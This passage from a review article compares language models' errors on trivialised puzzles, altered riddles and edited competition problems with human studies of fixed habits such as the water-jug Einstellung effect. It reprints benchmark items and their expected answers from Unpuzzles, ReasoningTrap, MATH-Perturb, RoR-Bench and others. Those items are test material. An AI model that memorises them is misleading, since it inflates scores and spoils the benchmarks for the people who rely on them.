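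The best-known demonstration is *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980), published by IREM de Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching. One of its members told 97 primary-school pupils that a boat was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked for the captain's age. Seventy-six of them calculated an age from the numbers. The group then gave several other absurd problems to different classes, and 127 of 171 younger pupils took the problems seriously, compared with 23 of 118 older ones.

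Some pupils seemed to defend their answers by assuming that the numbers they were given must be relevant. In a problem about red pencils that asked for his own age, one child answered 20. When the teacher pointed out that the child knew this was wrong, he blamed the teacher for not giving him the right numbers. Another pupil, told that there were 125 sheep and 5 dogs and asked for the shepherd's age, divided 125 by 5, explaining that adding or subtracting made the shepherd too old, while 25 seemed about right. These children could do arithmetic and judge whether a result was plausible, but they had also learned to expect every school problem to have an answer that comes from its numbers.

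The captain problem has no solution, however, so it tests whether a pupil will refuse to answer, whereas GSM-NoOp tests whether a solver can find an answer that exists. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, provides a closer comparison. She gave 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six word problems with and without a superfluous number. In one problem, 684 contestants enter a cycling race and 248 drop out, and the longer version adds that the contestants came from 10 countries.

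| | Without the extra number | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One-step problems | 48.8 | 45.0 |
| Two-step problems | 35.6 | 32.2 |

(Percentage of problems solved.)

The difference was not statistically significant, and Hickendorff concludes that the extra number did not hinder the pupils. But accuracy was lower with the extra number in all eight comparisons (four grades, two problem lengths), so a small effect seems more likely than none. She points out that Dutch schools teach mathematics through realistic situations, which may have prepared these pupils better than others.

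A remark about ten countries in a cycling race suggests no calculation, much like the neutral clauses that Qu and Gomes used as a control. Such remarks lowered the pupils' scores by 3 to 4 points and the three language models' scores by 2 to 8. The models were therefore about as distractible as the children on this kind of clause, even though they solved far more of the problems. The steep losses came from clauses written to look usable, such as the one about smaller kiwis, and these pupils were not tested on any clauses of that kind.

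## Famous puzzles and riddles altered to be easy

Trivialising a puzzle removes its difficulty, whereas adding a distractor clause gives the solver more to deal with. Anyone who can solve the original puzzle should find the trivialised version easier, but language models often do worse on it. The question about the man and the goat was an anecdotal example, and four studies from 2025 and 2026 have since looked for the effect in larger collections.

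### Chameleons on an island

In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

They can't. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third. Adding two to a count has the same effect on its remainder when divided by 3 as subtracting one, because the results differ by three. Every meeting therefore lowers all three remainders by one (with 0 going to 2), so counts that start with different remainders always have different remainders. The starting counts of 13, 15 and 17 have remainders of 1, 0 and 2, so no two counts can ever be zero at the same time. The purple and yellow counts would both have to be zero for all the chameleons to be maroon.

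Malek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, changed the 13 to 15. Each purple chameleon can now meet a different yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon.

OpenAI's o1 answered yes to this version, but it never mentioned pairing off the chameleons. It defined S as the remainder when the number of purple chameleons plus twice the number of yellow ones is divided by 3. It checked that no meeting changes S and found that S starts at 0. S would be 2 if all the chameleons were purple and 1 if all were yellow, which rules out both colors. From this o1 concluded that they can all turn maroon, although it had shown only that maroon was not ruled out. Gemini 1.5 Pro also used remainders, but it miscalculated the one for 47 maroon chameleons and answered no, the correct answer to the original puzzle.

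Both models used the method that solves the famous puzzle. The method is sound, and o1 applied it correctly to the new numbers, so o1 hardly lacked a procedure. Its mistake was to use the method on a question that no longer needed it.

### Ninety-seven pairs

The chameleon puzzle comes from Unpuzzles, a collection of 97 puzzles from Wikipedia and puzzle websites, each with a trivialised version written by hand. In another puzzle from the collection, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person changes the state of every locker, the second changes every second locker, the third every third, and so on, which leaves 10 lockers open. In the trivialised version, only the first two people walk past. The first opens every locker and the second closes every second one, so 50 stay open, but Gemini answered 10 for both versions.

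Four people marked the models' answers and recorded whether each solution to a trivialised puzzle contained borrowed content, meaning assumptions or steps from the original puzzle that did not belong in the solution. The last column of the table shows the share of wrong answers that contained borrowed content.

| Model | Originals | Trivialised | Accuracy drop | Wrong answers with borrowed content |
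|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 | not marked |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 | 82% |
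| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 | not marked |

(Accuracy in per cent. The paper's text gives smaller gaps of 9.1 points for o3 and 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which do not match its own table.)

Every model did worse on the easy versions. Even o3's drop is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The graders left o3 and DeepSeek-R1 out of their check for content borrowed from the original solutions, because these two models often gave only a final answer. Their wrong answers, too, were usually the answer to the original problem. Twenty-two of o1's 97 solutions and 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were nearly identical to the original solution from start to finish.

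A model could follow the original puzzle's solution even after working out facts that contradicted it. In one river-crossing puzzle, four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg together, and the edit raises the boat's limit from 100 kg to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and noted that the total was within the limit. It then wrote that they could not all cross at once because the boat could carry only 300 kg, and answered five crossings. In another puzzle, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left. Asked how many ducks there were, o1 claimed that "the chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks and gave the original riddle's answer, 3.

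The collection exaggerates how easily an edit fools a model, because its 97 pairs were selected for edits that worked. The puzzle writers were told to check that large models got each new version wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have the lowest score partly because the writers checked their edits on it. Later models were not yet available for this check, which may partly explain why they look better.

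A few items are also less clear than the researchers intended. In one, a man in the dark has blue, black and red socks, and the question is how many he must take out "to have one sock for each foot". The expected answer is 2. o1 answered 4, the number that guarantees a matching pair, which many people would want when getting dressed.

### The same logic in a new setting

To test whether the models could solve the easy questions without the famous wording, Malek and colleagues made context-shifted versions of 64 trivialised puzzles whose answers were numbers or simple categories. They asked o1 and a Gemini Flash model to rewrite each puzzle in different language and with a new setting, then checked the results and edited some of them. In one puzzle, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third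 team.

| Model | Originals | Trivialised | Context-shifted | Gain from the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 6 |
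| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 5 |

(Accuracy in per cent on the 64 puzzles.)

All nine models did better in the new setting, as the failed-recognition account predicts. With only 64 puzzles, a 9-point gain by a single model could be chance, but it is unlikely that all nine improved by chance.

But the new setting removed only about a fifth of the errors, raising average accuracy across the nine models from about 52% to 62%. o1 still failed 41% of the context-shifted puzzles. On the full collection, about four fifths of o1's wrong answers contained material from the original. If memory of the wording had caused all of those errors, rewording should have raised o1's accuracy far more than it did.

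One explanation is that the new settings did not hide the original puzzles well enough. The puzzle about football fans who convert each other to a third team is still recognisably the chameleon puzzle, and a model that recognises the structure may retrieve the same solution. Another is that the models had no reliable method for some of the easy questions and used steps from the original solutions instead. The questions may also be harder than they look. The football puzzle requires noticing that two equal groups can pair off, and without human scores it is hard to say how obvious that is.

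Even the modest gain is uncertain because of how the researchers chose the versions. A puzzle's wording can make it harder for reasons unrelated to fame, such as a clumsy sentence. The researchers kept trivialised puzzles that models failed, which favours hard wordings. They kept a context-shifted version only if the model that wrote it then solved it, which favours easy wordings, so some gain would appear even if memory played no part. Context-shifted versions of the original puzzles would have shown how much rewording alone changes accuracy.

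### Conditions that a model reads and then rejects

Jang and colleagues found that training a model for long reasoning can make it worse at altered puzzles, even though writing more gives it more chances to notice the edit. Their ReasoningTrap collection includes 80 trivialised puzzles based on ten well-known ideas. In one, a car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, and the attendant only has to send it to an empty space. In another, the task is to measure 3 gallons, and one of the jugs holds 3 gallons.

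Several of the models tested can answer with or without extended reasoning. The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the conventional models they were built from. They used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether the opening of each solution accounted for the question's conditions.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Took in the conditions, off | Took in the conditions, on |
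|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 84.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 86.2 | 97.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 89.3 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 80.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 | 73.0 | 97.7 |

(Percentages on the 80 puzzles. The pairs of names give the conventional model first.)

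With reasoning on, the two Qwen3 models recognized the conditions more often but solved far fewer of the puzzles. In one version of the Fibonacci puzzle about breeding rabbits, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth. A misprint is unlikely to explain that phrase, for the same reason it is unlikely to explain the missing wolf and cabbage.

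Jang and colleagues describe three ways this happens. A model may keep reinterpreting a plain statement, assume that the question contains a typing or translation error, or pay attention to only part of the instructions. They also measured how similar each paragraph of a model's working on the edited problems was to the original solution and to the correct new one. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. In reasoning models' wrong answers, that share tended to grow as the working went on, so the models often began on the right problem and drifted towards the famous one.

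This supports the failed-recognition account more directly than the context-shifted puzzles do. Qwen3-32B solved two thirds of the puzzles with reasoning off, so a missing procedure cannot explain why it failed so many more with reasoning on. The account needs a slight adjustment, though, because these models registered the edit but treated it as unintended.

The pattern is not universal. Reasoning made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and QwQ-32B did somewhat better than the model it came from. In Unpuzzles, the reasoning models o1 and o3 beat most of the conventional ones, but the models also differ in many other ways. The closest pair there is Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version. The Thinking version did worse on the trivialised puzzles (36% against 53%), which agrees with the Qwen3 results. But it was also 22 points behind on the context-shifted puzzles, so the fame of the original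 puzzles cannot explain its whole disadvantage.

The eighty puzzles are built on ten ideas, so they provide less information than eighty unrelated puzzles would. Some of the answers are also debatable. One puzzle asks for the fewest inspections needed to find a scroll whose position is already known. The expected answer is one, but a solver could reasonably answer zero.

The other half of ReasoningTrap is 84 competition problems with new conditions, and its results are harder to trust. On the 34 that came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% when the researchers cut its reasoning short. The same cut lowered its accuracy on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. Telling it that the problem contained no errors, or giving it a similar hint, raised accuracy on the edited problems to between 36.0% and 42.6%, which suggests that it failed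 some of them because it treated the question as mistaken. But o4-mini showed the reverse pattern on edited problems from the MATH collection, where more room to reason raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 38.5%.

The answer key may be part of the trouble. Three of the six sample problems that the researchers print have faulty answers. One asks for all real x such that

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2,

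and the key lists 3 and −1, although −1 makes the denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters are the digits 1 to 9 in some order and the first six are consecutive. But (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84. The third asks for the least value of a sum in which one number can get as close to 1 as desired without reaching it, so no least value exists. A hasty solver is more likely than a careful one to agree with a key like this, which could make short working look better than it is. The puzzles don't have this problem to the same degree, because most of their answers can be checked at a glance.

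### Muddy children in new stories

Editing a puzzle to make it easy changes its wording and logic at the same time. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) changes them separately in puzzles about what people can work out from each other's answers.

The best known of these is the Muddy Children puzzle. Each child sees every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then asks in repeated rounds whether each child knows if their own is. Suppose two are muddy. In the first round, each muddy child sees one muddy forehead and can't tell. But if either of them were clean, the other would have seen no mud at all and known immediately. Nobody did, so both know in the second round. In general, if k children are muddy and the father announced at least q, the muddy ones know in round

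k − q + 1

and the clean ones know one round later.

Gabay and colleagues told this puzzle through seven stories. Three are classics, about muddy children, wise men with coloured hats and islanders with blue eyes. They invented the other four, about a safety inspection, a health screening, an Olympic qualifier and a singing contest. In the Olympic story, a coach gives each gymnast a list of who else has reached the final.

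They also made a version in which each person sees only a random selection of the others, so the formula no longer works. All of these puzzles had ten people, an announcement that at least eight had the hidden property, and a question about the third round. At the start, 56 combinations of people could have the property (45 combinations of eight people, 10 of nine and 1 of all ten). The solver has to work out what everybody would have said under each combination and rule out those that conflict with the answers given.

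The table shows macro F1, the average of a model's F1 scores for yes and for no. Each F1 score combines precision (how often the model is correct when it gives that answer) with recall (how often it gives that answer when that answer is correct). A perfect score is 1, and guessing yes or no at random would score about 0.5.

| Model | Full view, classic stories | Full view, new stories | Partial view, classic stories | Partial view, new stories |
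|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story barely hurt performance when everybody could see everybody else. The models applied the classic solution to gymnasts and patients, so they had stored more than the text of the classic puzzles. But a stored formula would be enough for that, and performance collapsed when the formula stopped working. Gabay and colleagues call this pattern-based reasoning, in which a model matches the problem to a familiar template, however different the story, and applies the template's solution. They conclude that the models have limited ability to work out from first principles what others know, which is a version of the missing-procedure account.

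The partial-view puzzles also take far more work, so occasional errors could explain part of the collapse. Checking ten people's answers in 56 combinations takes up to 560 checks in the first round alone. A solver that used the right method but made errors on 0.2% of checks would have only a 37% chance of getting 500 checks all right. Partial-view puzzles with three or four people would show whether the models can use the method.

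GPT-5's results also point to failed recognition. On the partial-view puzzles, it scored 0.56 with the new stories and 0.34 with the classic ones, though the logic was identical. The researchers suggest that the classic stories triggered misleading associations. This is the clearest case in their data of a context-shifted version helping. GPT-5-nano showed the reverse, but its score of 0.08 is so far below chance that it must have answered "I don't know" to most of these questions or systematically reversed the answers. To learn how much of this comes from a model's training data, researchers have to control the training, as some have done with knights-and-knaves puzzles.

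The main comparison covers only four of the nine models tested. The other five, including Claude Opus 4.6 (46% correct), did no better than chance on the ordinary Muddy Children puzzle. The prompt required the answer on the first line, followed by the explanation. Some otherwise strong models may have failed because, unlike reasoning models, models without extended reasoning can't work the problem out before writing that line.

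### Riddles with the trick removed

Some edited questions are so easy that a model is unlikely to fail them because it lacks a procedure for solving them. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday, and the answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is the day after Sunday. Another altered riddle asks how one egg can be left in a basket of six after five people take one each.

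Nine models each answered all 60 questions ten times, and 100 adults each answered three riddles and three altered versions on paper. The models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. The adults averaged 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions. Of the models' wrong answers to altered versions, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

The researchers also checked whether each model had memorised the riddles by giving it the first 40% of each riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. The last column shows how many of the 30 riddles each model reproduced almost exactly.

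| Model | Riddles | Altered versions | Riddles reproduced almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

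(Percentages.)

Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them, but this is weak evidence of recall, because a more capable model might do better at both. A second analysis avoids this problem by adjusting for differences between models and between riddles. When a model's continuation of a riddle was one standard deviation closer to the real text, its odds of solving the riddle were 1.43 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.84), but its odds of solving the altered version were only 0.76 times as high (0.64 to 0.90). That is equivalent to a 50% chance of solving the altered version falling to about 43%.

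Remembering a riddle therefore helped models solve the original but hurt them on the altered version, as expected from interference. The effect is moderate, though, and a model can evidently remember a riddle and still solve its altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered versions, compared with 35% for Claude. The researchers estimate that Gemini looked for a trick in about 3% of the altered versions, while the other models did so in 36% to 78%.

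These results favour failed recognition more strongly than the other studies do, since few people would doubt that GPT-5.4 can subtract five eggs from six. Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is sensible, because questions that look like riddles nearly always contain one. They reply that the models are still responding to a question's appearance rather than its meaning. The wording does encourage the models to expect a trick, since "How is this possible?" implies that something is odd. However, most people given the same wording gave the plain answer.

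The study provides little evidence about models using extended reasoning. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and the researchers report that extended reasoning was off for all nine models. However, they left most settings at their defaults, and Malek and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model, so the two Gemini models may have done some reasoning anyway. That could partly explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's smaller drop, but any such reasoning did not prevent Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop. None of the four studies has a result that clearly comes from a 2026 model with extended reasoning on. The small drops for o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that the weakness is shrinking, but the Qwen3 results are a reason not to assume that more reasoning will remove it.

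Several altered versions have more than one defensible answer. The researchers noticed this after planning the study, and they counted some of the alternatives as correct in the scores above, but not all. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, and the answer key gives four people, but three people could also have one each with a fish left over. Another altered version asks when Christmas ends, and the key gives December 25, although the season runs into January in the church calendar. Such items lower the models' scores more than people's, because a model trained on the original is more likely to give the unusual answer.

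The comparison with people has a more serious weakness. The researchers excluded the 8 of 600 trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so almost none of the people had the original answer in mind when they read an altered version, whereas the models had learned most of the original answers. The study therefore cannot show whether people who knew the original answers would be any better at avoiding them.

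### People who have practised one method

The psychologist Abraham Luchins tested people under that temptation in 1942. In the example that Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) gives, jugs A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

Some people first solved several jug problems that all had the same solution. They then had to measure 18 units using jugs of 15, 39 and 3 units. The method they had practised still works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3), but adding 15 and 3 is simpler. They tended to use the long method, while people without the practice saw the short one at once.

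o1's answer about the chameleons resembles needless work, which is a milder failure than a wrong answer. Luchins also used problems that only the short method solves, which are closer to a trivialised puzzle whose old answer is wrong. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, repeated the experiment with 81 students and varied the amount of practice. After practising, each student solved two problems that allowed either method, one that allowed only the short method, and two more that allowed either.

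| Practice problems | Solved the problem that needs the short method | Short method on both of the first two | Short method on both of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 76 | 95 |
| 1 | 89 | 22 | 89 |
| 5 | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 20 | 75 | 12 | 38 |
| 40 | 43 | 7 | 29 |

(Percentage of students.)

The groups were small, but the effect of practice was large. Nearly all the unpractised students solved the problem that needed the short method, compared with fewer than half of those who had first done 40 practice problems. The practised students who failed knew how to subtract one jug from another but did not do it, which is the failed-recognition account applied to people. Failing an easy variant of a familiar problem therefore does not by itself show that a solver cannot reason.

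Warnings helped people only partly, much as the hints did with Qwen3-32B. When Luchins told participants "Don't be blind", more than half found the short method, according to Futility Closet. But the abstract of a 1950 follow-up by Luchins and Luchins, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, describes most of their attempts to prevent or weaken the habit as ineffective.

A single problem that the old method could not solve helped some of the students more. In the group with ten practice problems, nobody used the short method on both of the first two problems. After the problem that required it, 60% used it on both of the last two. The same test would be easy to run on a language model by putting one solved trivialised puzzle in the prompt before another based on a different original. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) describes a related experiment, in which worked examples raised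 the accuracy of two Llama models and GPT-4o without changing how many steps they took. That experiment used ordinary mathematics problems, so it did not test whether one counterexample would stop a model from treating the next easy question as a famous hard one.

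## Competition problems edited so that the known solution fails

Memorised steps still work when an edit changes only a problem's numbers, but when an edit makes the known method fail, the model has to notice the change and find another method. The same is true of trivialised puzzles, except that their new solutions are obvious. Competition problems often become harder when edited this way, so a model can fail either because it missed the edit or because it noticed the edit but could not solve the new problem.

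### Three presenters at a round table

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American competition problems. The original method still works after the simple edit, which is usually a change of numbers. The hard edit changes only a little text, but makes the original method fail and requires more advanced skills. Both edits change the answer, so a model cannot succeed by repeating a memorised one.

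In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the question is how likely they are to be sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 groups of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the question is how likely it is that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then sit between the other two. Of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices, 10 × 2 = 20 meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36.

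Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly inferred that all three must sit together, but it overlooked the order and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 further attempts, so it evidently had a method for the new problem but used it unreliably. Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of its mistakes to this error of reverting to the original question.

Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the variants, and a second annotator checked each answer. The researchers also reviewed every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the answer key.

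| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits | Drop from originals to hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 21.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 31.5 |
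| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 26.5 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 15.4 |

(Accuracy in per cent. The paper's summary gives 16.5 points for o1-mini because it counts from the simple edits.)

The simple edits lowered most models' accuracy only slightly. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, is the clear exception. It solved 32% of the originals that came from MATH's training problems, but only 7% of their simple variants and 5% of the originals that came from the test problems. It had probably memorised solutions to some of the training problems without learning a method that worked when the numbers changed.

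The hard edits lowered every model's score. Among the strong models, the three reasoning models lost the fewest points. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the hard edits with extended reasoning than without it, but on trivialised puzzles it did better without it. This makes sense if much of the drop on the hard edits comes from the difficulty of the new problems, since a longer chain of thought helps more with a hard problem than with an obvious one.

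### Reuse of the old method or a harder problem?

To separate memorisation from ordinary failure on a harder problem, Huang and colleagues examined problems where a model failed the hard variant but solved the original or the simple variant. o1-mini had 56 such problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 115. They compared each wrong solution with correct solutions to the easier versions. They treated calculation errors, missed cases and gaps in knowledge as ordinary failures. They classed an error as memorisation if the model kept an assumption that the edit had removed, or used the old technique without checking that it still applied. From an inspection of 20 errors, they estimated that memorisation caused 40% of these failures for o1-mini and 25% for Claude.

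Forty per cent of 56 problems is about 22, or 8 points of accuracy on the full set, which is half of o1-mini's drop. The same calculation for Claude gives about 10 of its 26 points. But with a sample of 20, the true share could easily be anywhere from 19% to 64%, or 4 to 13 points for o1-mini. Reuse of the old method therefore probably explains a substantial part of these drops, but 20 cases are too few to show whether it explains most of them.

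Some of the classifications are also debatable. One original problem asks for all integers n such that

⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The hard version replaces the 4 and the 2 in the denominators with 9 and 3, and asks only for the smallest n. o1-mini found both solutions, 10 and 13, and gave both of them as its answer. Huang and colleagues count this as memorising what the original asked for. However, the model had solved the harder equation, so its mistake was in reading the request. The method hardly changes here either, because the original solution treats even and odd n separately and the new one does the same with remainders after division by 3.

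Models seldom returned the original problem's answer, doing so in 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard variants and in fewer than 10% of errors for most models. Borrowed material was far more common in o1's wrong answers to the trivialised puzzles. These measures differ, since a response can borrow material without repeating the original answer, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if difficulty matters more here.

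Huang and colleagues also tested the models with the original problem and its solution in the prompt. Scores on the hard variants rose for 12 of the 18 models, fell for three and stayed the same for three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 38.7% to 49.5%, compared with 40.9% when the prompt instead contained a random solved problem from the same subject. The old solution therefore helped this model more than it misled it.

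When shown the old solution, o1-mini solved 24 problems that it had previously failed, but it also failed 24 that it had previously solved. The researchers stress the second group, which they take as evidence that the example misled the model. Some of those reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, like Claude's on the round-table question. A repeat run without the example would have shown how many to expect from inconsistency alone.

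The annotators deliberately made the hard variants more difficult than the original problems. A better control would be problems that need the new methods but do not resemble any well-known problem. If models solved those more often than the hard variants, the resemblance itself would be hurting their performance.

### Two cars that never meet

Difficulty can explain much less of the drop on RoR-Bench. Yan, Xu and colleagues built this Chinese collection for *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), mostly from primary-school exercises and children's puzzles that leading models handle well. Seventeen annotators changed a phrase or so in each problem. The new version had to need a completely different idea and have one reasonable answer. A moderator then checked every pair of original and edited problems. The collection has 158 text pairs and 57 pairs with images.

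In one original problem, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the edited version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. o1 failed this question in Chinese and in an English translation. The Chinese phrase means that the cars move apart, but the English translation, "travel in the opposite directions", can also describe cars approaching each other, so the English failure is weaker evidence.

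The last two columns of the table show the results when the prompt guaranteed that the problems were correct and told the model to take them literally.

| Model | Originals | Edited | Originals, with guarantee | Edited, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
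| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 80.0 | 25.1 | 79.2 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 21.3 | 68.5 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 13.2 | 36.2 | 13.5 |

(Accuracy in per cent on the text problems, averaged over five attempts. GPT-4o marked the answers.)

o1 lost 56 points on these mostly elementary problems, while o1-mini lost 16 on competition problems that had become harder. If models failed mainly because they could not carry out the new method, the pattern should be the reverse. Many of the correct answers on RoR-Bench are also of a kind that exercises rarely have, such as "they will never meet", and a model that expects an ordinary exercise will not look for them. This fits the failed-recognition account better than the missing-procedure account, since a model that can calculate when two cars meet hardly lacks the means to see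 that cars driving apart do not.

Guaranteeing to models that a problem is correct tests whether they took the edits for misprints. With the guarantee, o1 regained 11 of the 56 points it had lost, and models regained about 5 of 52 on average, so suspected misprints explain only a small part of the drop. The test may understate that part, because 32 of the text problems have no solution, and the guarantee wrongly suggests that they do. One of them asks which way the smoke of an electric locomotive drifts. The guarantee also made some models too literal about the original problems. When asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness and gave no definite answer.

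The unsolvable problems do not account for the low scores. Even if o1 failed all 32 of them, it would have solved only about 37% of the other 126.

### The answer becomes a given

Writing such edits by hand is slow, and someone has to solve each new problem to make the answer key. In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid solving new problems by reversing existing ones. They hide one number in a problem, supply the original answer as a known fact, and ask for the hidden number. For example, the original problem says that Tim has 5 books and Mike has 7, and asks how many they have together. The reversed problem says that Tim has 5 and that they have 12 together, and asks how many Mike has. The answer is the hidden 7, which is now found by subtraction instead of addition.

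Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each reversed problem in natural language. It then solved the problem and rejected it if the answer was not unique or if the text revealed the hidden number. A problem entered the collection only if the model's answer matched the hidden number. This guards well against errors in the answer key, but it also removes sound problems that the model could not solve, so the remaining problems may be easier than the full set.

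Reversal has no consistent effect on difficulty. Across the 20 open models tested, average accuracy fell from 80% to 77% on GSM8K but rose from 14% to 23% on the 2025 AIME, a much harder competition. On the AIME, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 1.1% to 23.2%, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 41.8% to 28.9%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the gains partly reflect low starting scores and the small number of problems. Guessing may also contribute, since AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, while the numbers given in a problem are often small.

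On MATH-500, some models failed reversed problems whose originals they had solved and solved others whose originals they had failed, so average scores don't show how many results changed. Models also failed many reversed GSM8K problems that they still solved when the names and numbers were changed instead. Models of the same family tended to fail the same reversed problems, which suggests a cause in their shared training, although related models probably share ordinary weaknesses too.

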